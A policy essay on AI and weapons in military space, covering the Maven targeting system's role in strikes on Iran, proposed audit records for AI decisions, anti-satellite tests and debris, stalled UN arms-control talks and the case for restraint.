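A Chinese company, MizarVision, used AI to find American bases and aircraft in satellite images and published the results. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on four entities, some of them for supplying imagery that enabled Iranian strikes, and The EurAsian Times reports that MizarVision was among the targets. It is uncertain how much the company helped Iran. A person in China's defence industry told The Philadelphia Inquirer that MizarVision analysed publicly available Western images and had no real-time access to American satellites. If so, it mainly labelled images that others had already sold, which AI has made cheap enough for a small company to do.

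### Maven and the war in Iran

The American side used AI on a far larger scale. Maven Smart System helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that use of the classified version rose by 89% in a month. The most text its language models handled in a single day rose about 45-fold. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image-recognition software.

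Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. There is no public evidence that Maven fired at anything by itself. But the software influences those decisions because it determines which objects are labeled and which weapon is listed first. An officer who approves the first suggestion is "in the loop" but has less control than that phrase implies. The Pentagon has not published how long people spent on each target or how often they rejected a suggestion.

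On the first day of the war, American strikes killed at least 175 people at a school next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Breaking Defense notes that such errors also happened before AI, and no public evidence shows that Maven chose the school or missed a warning. AI adds danger by speeding up strikes, because a force that hits 1,000 targets in a day can act on many outdated records before anybody notices that one is wrong. Stanley argues that people and machines checking each other will make fewer mistakes than either alone, which is plausible if the people have time to check.

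Maven also shows how a company's terms of use can become a military problem. Its language model was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department would never again depend on a single model. Ukraine's dependence on Starlink is a similar problem, but Starlink's 11,000 satellites would take much longer to replace than a language model.

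### Keeping a record of the decision

The Space Review article proposes a practical remedy, which is to require software that makes such choices to keep records that an investigator can check later. Ordinary logs record what happened. The proposed record would also contain:

- what the system observed and how confident it was
- which options it had and how it scored each of them
- which version of the model was running at that moment

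The article also recommends that the Pentagon require these records in contracts and test them before it accepts a system. It proposes that companies and the government agree in peacetime on whose traffic comes first in an emergency and how to compensate customers who lose service. American telephone companies already work under similar priority rules. Under another proposal, a named official would have the power to overrule the software and would be accountable for the result.

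Such a record would let the Pentagon identify which fault to fix. In the Ukrainian case, it would have shown whether the network cut off a terminal because of the terminal's speed or a missing registration. After the strike on the school, it could have shown the date of the information and whether the system had marked it as old.

A record that a model scored one target 0.92 and another 0.87 does not explain why, and an explanation written afterwards by a second model may only be a plausible story, as the article warns. The armed forces would also keep these records secret, so the records would help military investigators more than the public or a foreign government. Even so, storing the data costs little and takes none of the decision-maker's time, so the usual objection that safety slows an army down does not apply.

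### Does sharing a network protect it?

One hopeful view is that countries will not attack satellites that they and their trading partners also use. Russia's behaviour gives this view some support. Russia showed in 2021 that it can destroy a satellite with a missile, yet it is not known to have destroyed any Starlink satellite in more than four years of war.

But shared use is probably not the main reason Russia has not shot down Starlink satellites. Destroying one satellite out of 11,000 would barely affect the service, and the debris could hit Russian spacecraft. If Russian troops' access to Starlink had protected the satellites, the danger should have risen sharply after the troops lost that access in February 2026. Vladimir Solovyov, a Russian television host, did suggest attacking the satellites or the factories that make the terminals, but he often makes such threats, and no attack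 on the satellites is known to have followed.

There is stronger evidence that commercial satellites have become targets. The Russian cyberattack on Viasat in 2022 was aimed at Ukraine's military communications, but it also cut the remote links to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Later that year a Russian diplomat told the UN that commercial satellites used in war "may become a legitimate target for retaliation". In a 2022 paper, Chinese military researchers called for ways to disable Starlink, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that Chinese strategists favour attacking communications satellites in general. The United States is also preparing to counter large constellations, which General Whiting has made a priority. SpaceX tells investors that serving conflict zones may expose it to retaliation, and that an attack on many satellites could set off a chain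 of collisions that makes whole orbits unusable.

Every country with satellites in low orbit has a reason to avoid weapons that create debris, because the debris could hit its own satellites. China's reason grows stronger as Guowang and Qianfan expand. This gives countries no reason to avoid jamming or hacking, which create no debris. Those attacks are also the most likely to cut off a hospital along with an army headquarters, because both depend on the same satellites and software.

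## Attempts to set limits, and the case for and against restraint

Fear of debris has led many countries to promise not to blow up satellites in tests, but it has not stopped countries from jamming or hacking them. Proposals to ban weapons in orbit have made far less progress, and rules on military AI contain little about space.

### The promise not to blow up satellites

This century, four countries have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile.

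| Country and date | Height of the collision | Trackable pieces of debris |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | about 865 km | more than 3,500 |
| United States, February 2008 | about 250 km | about 175 |
| India, March 2019 | about 280 km | about 130 |
| Russia, November 2021 | about 480 km | more than 1,800 |

The thin air in low orbit slows debris until it falls and burns up, which takes longer at greater heights. At 250 km most pieces come down within weeks, but at 865 km they can stay up for decades. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, more than 2,500 pieces from the Chinese test were still in orbit 18 years later, about nine-tenths of all the catalogued debris left from such tests. The Russian debris was lower, but the International Space Station still had to move to avoid some of it in June 2022.

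These counts leave out most of the fragments, because radars mainly track pieces larger than about 10 cm. Destroying a ten-ton satellite could create 5,000 to 15,000 pieces that large and at least 250,000 between 1 and 10 cm, according to an infographic from Secure World Foundation (2022). A piece as small as 1 cm can wreck a satellite. If collisions create debris faster than the atmosphere removes it, each one makes the next more likely. *On the Increased Risk of Kessler Syndrome by Anti-Satellite Tests* (Liang, Fanto and Signoracci, 2023) uses a statistical model to show that missile tests can greatly raise the chance of runaway growth in debris.

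The United States does not count its 2008 shootdown of a failed spy satellite as a weapons test. It said the satellite was falling to Earth with a tank of toxic fuel. According to an essay from NIPP (2022), an American defence-policy institute, engineers had only three months to modify three missile-defence interceptors, and the United States hit the satellite at a very low altitude to limit the debris.

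In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, points out that this wording allows a country to fire such a missile at a simulated target. A country that makes the promise can also build the missiles and use them in a war. The promise therefore does not conflict with the "total orbital supremacy" that Pete Hegseth wants (The Washington Times, 2026) or with General Whiting's call for weapons that destroy satellites.

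Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same promise within six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 countries had joined the United States. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on every country to make the promise. China and Russia voted against and India abstained. The United States is the only one of the four countries in the table that has made it.

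The United States gave up little by making the promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that these tests have little military value for anyone. Everybody can see who carried one out, and the debris threatens friends as well as enemies. A country can also find out whether its missile works by running a missile-defence test instead, which is usually harder because a warhead may arrive at any time among decoys, while a satellite follows a predictable path.

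Anti-satellite missiles and missile defence interceptors are closely related, as a rough calculation shows. A missile launched at speed v can travel at most v²/g over flat ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Fired straight up, it rises half as far, v²/(2g), so a missile with a range of 2,000 km can reach a satellite about 1,000 km up. Governments can hardly ban anti-satellite missiles without also limiting missile defence, which the United States refuses to do. The test promise avoided this problem by limiting tests, which are visible, rather than the missiles themselves.

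### Banning weapons or limiting behaviour

China and Russia want a treaty that would forbid countries to place weapons in space or to threaten or use force against objects there. They presented a draft in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Its definition of a weapon covers any object in space "produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt things in space, in the air or on Earth (quoted in Mai and Mathe, 2025, *2025 Outer Space Security Conference Report*).

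That definition depends on an object's purpose. It would cover a jammer in orbit and a Golden Dome interceptor, but not a robotic arm built for refuelling, even though the arm could also disable a satellite. The draft also does not stop countries from keeping anti-satellite missiles on the ground. China could have carried out its 2007 test without violating the treaty, because the target was its own satellite.

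Raju reports that the United States objects that the draft defines weapons poorly, ignores many threats and has no reliable way to check compliance. These are real faults. But since September 2026 the United States has also had a more direct reason to oppose the draft, which would probably ban the weapons the country says it has in orbit.

For years American diplomats opposed the draft without offering an alternative, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The United States and its allies then began to propose rules of behaviour, starting with the test promise. Some speakers at the conference that Mai and Mathe describe replied that voluntary promises cannot replace law. One such promise was not to be the first to place weapons in space, which Russia has championed but few other spacefaring countries have made.

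Each side's proposal would mainly restrict the other. The Chinese and Russian draft treaty would bar American interceptors from orbit but let China and Russia keep their ground-based missiles. The American pledge on testing would stop China and Russia from testing those missiles on satellites but let the United States put interceptors in orbit.

The disagreement worsened in 2025. The General Assembly has passed a resolution on preventing an arms race in space almost every year since the 1980s. When a UN committee voted on it that autumn, only the United States and Israel voted against. The American delegation objected to its mention of the Russian-Chinese draft, which the delegation called "a failure".

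A UN working group has until 2028 to reconcile the two approaches. It replaced two separate groups, one for rules of behaviour and one for a treaty, and is supposed to meet for two five-day sessions a year, according to nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026). *Open in Name Only*, by the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, describes how the first session, in April 2025, stalled over procedure. Russia raised many of the objections. In July the group agreed on an agenda and decided to let outside organisations attend if no country objected, which West and a co-author considered cautious progress.

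The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) lists a third session in July 2026. By early December the second year of talks had ended with "arguably very little" to show for it, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense report. Agreement is still possible, since a smaller group of government experts agreed in 2024 on elements that a binding treaty could include.

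### The suspected Russian nuclear weapon

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit. They later pointed to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in 2022 into an orbit about 2,000 km up, where radiation is unusually strong. Russia said the satellite was testing equipment there and denied planning to put nuclear weapons in space. The UN secretary-general's report *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) refers only to "allegations" about an unnamed state. No public evidence shows that Russia has put a nuclear warhead in orbit, which would break the Outer Space Treaty.

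A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage satellites in the same way as the 1962 Starfish Prime nuclear test did, but there are now roughly 17,000 working satellites, compared with about two dozen then. Large constellations may have made such a weapon more attractive, because its radiation could damage much of a network at once. The radiation would damage Chinese and Russian satellites too, so the threat is most believable from a country that depends on space much less than its enemy does.

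In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and to call on countries not to develop them for that purpose. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it should cover every kind of weapon in space. A Russian draft that did so failed in May, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention.

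The veto is only weak evidence that Russia is building the weapon. The American and Japanese text went further than the 1967 treaty, which bans placing such weapons in orbit but not developing them. Russia may have wanted to protect a secret programme, or only to deny the United States a diplomatic victory. An inspection satellite might detect radiation from a warhead if it flew close enough, but countries are also trying to discourage such unannounced approaches.

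### Rules on military AI

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and developers must test them under realistic conditions.

The directive applies to weapons in space but has no special rules for them. It exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some jammers do. An orbital jammer that chose its own targets might therefore avoid the review, even though jamming the wrong satellite during a nuclear crisis could be disastrous. The directive does not cover tracking and warning software that is not part of a weapon.

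In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, provides no way to check compliance, and covers only the final decision. In the 1983 Petrov incident, humans controlled that decision, but the danger came from a satellite system's false alarm.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes two arguments over definitions that matter for space, although the negotiators were not discussing space.

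China, Israel, Russia and the United States want the talks to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons, while most countries want to drop the word. Destroying an uncrewed satellite normally kills nobody, so a rule limited to lethal weapons could exclude almost every attack in orbit. Negotiators considered adding a sentence to prevent this, and the United States and Israel initially supported the idea.

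The other argument is about which tasks a weapon must perform to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore want a definition that requires the weapon to identify, select and engage a target. Most others think selecting and engaging are enough. In Golden Dome, satellites might identify a missile, software on the ground might select it, and an interceptor might hit it. The network would do all three, but if a rule were applied to each machine separately, perhaps none of them would count as an autonomous weapon.

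In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in favour, and one on military AI with 167. The United States and Russia voted against both, although the United States had supported the autonomous-weapons resolution a year earlier. The resolution on military AI scheduled three days of informal talks for June 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea have started a series of summits on military AI outside the UN. At the third summit, in February 2026, about one in three of the countries attending signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

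The Geneva talks reached their deadline in November 2026. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by then. CNA's article of the same title (2026) says that American and Russian opposition weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future rules would be binding.

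None of these efforts treats AI in space as a subject of its own. The secretary-general's 2025 report on new technology covers AI and space in separate chapters. In another UN report, on military AI, he summarised eleven topics that governments wanted to discuss, and space was not among them. Some speakers at the space security conference said that existing rules offer little guidance on AI in satellites. Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons are unlikely to deal with a satellite that steers itself, because it may not be a weapon, and diplomats who discuss space still disagree about what counts as one.

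### The case for restraint and the objections to it

Restraint means giving up or delaying something a country could do, in the hope of being safer as a result. In military space, the case for it rests on four claims:

- Destroying satellites creates debris that also harms the attacker.
- Unreliable software may mistake a harmless event for an attack and start a conflict that nobody wanted.
- Weapons near important satellites give each side a reason to strike first.
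- A lead in weapons or software does not last, because rivals copy it or find a way around it.

Countries depend on satellites to very different degrees, which weakens the claim about debris because it assumes that everyone has a lot to lose. If debris hit the world's broadband satellites at random, American companies would lose about 22 satellites for each Chinese one and nearly 400 for each Russian one. A government that compares losses this way might see debris as a weapon in itself.

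These ratios exaggerate the difference, because a huge network can spare a satellite more easily than a small group of spy satellites can. China also has astronauts in orbit and plans many more satellites. Russia has less to lose in orbit, but it would risk its relationship with China. By this argument, China and the United States have good reason for restraint, and Russia has a weaker one. Some American officers agree. In a 2024 paper quoted by Secure World Foundation, General Saltzman argued that the Space Force should protect American advantages without giving rivals a reason to turn to destructive attacks.

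Cheating is a more general problem. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country gets 3 if both countries hold back, 4 if it alone cheats, and 2 if neither holds back. Suppose they play once a year, and a country gives each year's payoff w times the weight of the previous year's. If it cheats, its rival finds out after k years and never cooperates again. Holding back is then worth 3/(1 − w), and cheating is worth (4 − 2wᵏ)/(1 − w), so holding back is at least as good as cheating if wᵏ is one half or more.

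| Time until the rival discovers cheating | How much the country must value next year compared with this one |
|---|---|
| 1 year | at least 50% |
| 4 years | at least 84% |
| 10 years | at least 93% |

A country that expects a war soon will care less about the long-term benefits of restraint, so restraint is hardest to maintain when it matters most. Detecting violations quickly can partly offset this problem. Other countries can detect a destructive test almost at once, but the United States took four years to correct its mistake about Soviet missiles, and it might never discover that a rival had skipped tests on its satellite software.

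Cheating matters less when restraint also benefits the country that practises it. If a missile-warning program gives false alarms, its owner is the first to suffer, so a careful government would want to test its own program even if its rival did not. Cheating is a stronger objection where speed decides the outcome, because a rival with fast but mediocre software might win before better software was ready. That could happen during the boost phase of a missile's flight, when seconds matter, but it is less likely in a satellite chase that takes 17 hours.

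Supporters of weapons in orbit say these weapons prevent attacks, because an enemy will leave American satellites alone if it fears for its own. This is a reasonable argument for having some way to respond, but the response need not come from orbit. A country can also make an attack less worthwhile by keeping spare satellites. One speaker quoted by Mai and Mathe thought the pressure to "use it or lose it" was greater in space than on Earth, since even a weak country can threaten a strong one's satellites. A weapon orbiting near its target is vulnerable in the same way. A jammer on the ground is easier to hide and protect, so its owner can wait to use it, although it cannot reach satellites below its horizon.

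It may also be too late for restraint, because rivals already have the weapons. On 5 December 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and tried to hide it. The weapon was for missile defence, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). America's allies are arming too. Britain had been the only permanent member of the Security Council not actively pursuing anti-satellite weapons, but its 2025 defence review proposed investing in them.

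If Paparo is right, an American lead in orbital interceptors would be short, which supports the claim that such gains do not last. But China may have begun its project before Golden Dome, in which case American restraint would not have prevented it. A short lead can also be decisive if a war starts during it.

Still, armed rivals can agree on limits. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in space in 1963 and limited missile defences in 1972, each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. These agreements restricted the testing of some weapons and the number of others. Getting rid of existing weapons is harder, so rules about tests, approaches and interference have a better chance today than a ban on all weapons in orbit.

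### Five possible measures

The table compares five limits that governments could adopt separately.

| Measure | What it limits | How others would notice a breach | Who resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No destructive tests | Blowing up satellites for practice | Radars would track the debris | China and Russia voted against the UN resolution, and India abstained |
| Notice and distance rules for close approaches | Unannounced approaches to foreign satellites | Governments and companies would see the manoeuvre | Armed forces and spy agencies that inspect rivals' satellites |
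| No interference with early-warning satellites | Jamming, blinding, hacking or attacking them | The owner would lose data, but might not know why | Planners who want to defeat the missile defences that these satellites support |
| Human approval for force | Weapons that attack without a person's decision | Outsiders could rarely tell | The United States and Russia oppose binding rules |
| Testing before deployment | The use of unproven software | Only test records, a spy or a visible failure would show it | Officials who judge programmes by their speed |

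A ban on destructive tests is the easiest limit to check. The State Department called the American promise "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). The Federation of American Scientists suggests extending it to any test that creates debris, including tests of weapons already in orbit. That would partly address the complaint that the American promise is too narrow. It would also cover a test in which a Golden Dome interceptor hit a satellite. Tests against missiles might need an exception, since most of the debris would soon fall back to Earth.

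Rules for close approaches could rely on the same tracking networks, but satellites would often breach a simple minimum distance by accident, because those in low orbit constantly pass within 100 km of one another. A better rule would cover satellites that match another's orbit or stay nearby. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on something similar for warships in 1972, when they promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships. More than 140 countries also subscribe to a voluntary code that includes openness about missile and rocket launches.

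Advance notice of approaches would make warning software more useful. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is hostile and the software flags every approach. If owners announced nine-tenths of the harmless ones, about 100 unannounced harmless approaches would remain for each hostile one. The chance that an unannounced approach was hostile would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, so operators could concentrate on fewer, more suspicious cases. An attacker could lie in its announcement, but it would have to follow the announced path or reveal the lie.

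A promise not to interfere with early-warning satellites would do the most to prevent a false alarm from becoming a nuclear war. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their warning systems that could lead to nuclear war. New START, the last arms treaty that protected satellites used to monitor the other side's missiles, expired in February 2026.

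Most early-warning satellites fly so high that few existing missiles can reach them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Countries would therefore lose little for now by agreeing not to attack them with missiles. Jamming, hacking and close approaches are harder to rule out. The same satellites can also guide missile defences and detect conventional missile launches in a regional war, so an enemy has a military reason to blind them. The United States is adding to that reason by deploying many low-orbit satellites to track missiles for Golden Dome. China and Russia might agree to spare a few high satellites that only give warning, but they are unlikely to promise the same for hundreds that help to shoot down their missiles.

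Nobody can check from the ground whether a person approved an attack, because a jammer's signal looks the same either way. A narrow rule could still be useful. Requiring human approval for every attack on a satellite would be a small burden where the attacker has hours to decide, as in a long chase. The same rule would be a far greater burden for boost-phase interceptors, because each second of delay increases the number of interceptors a country needs. UN secretary-general António Guterres has urged all nuclear-armed countries to agree that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would extend the Biden–Xi statement to Russia and others, but it would have the same weakness.

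Testing software before deployment is the easiest measure for one country to adopt alone, though it is the hardest to enforce from outside. The Pentagon already requires tests for autonomous weapons, but Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 pushes against such requirements. Independent testers with the power to delay a release would help, as would records of the software's decisions that investigators could check. Sharing test results with a rival would be risky, because they might reveal weaknesses or show that the software was good enough to worry the rival. A government could instead publish how long it tests warning software, what kinds of false alarm it tests against and who can stop a release.
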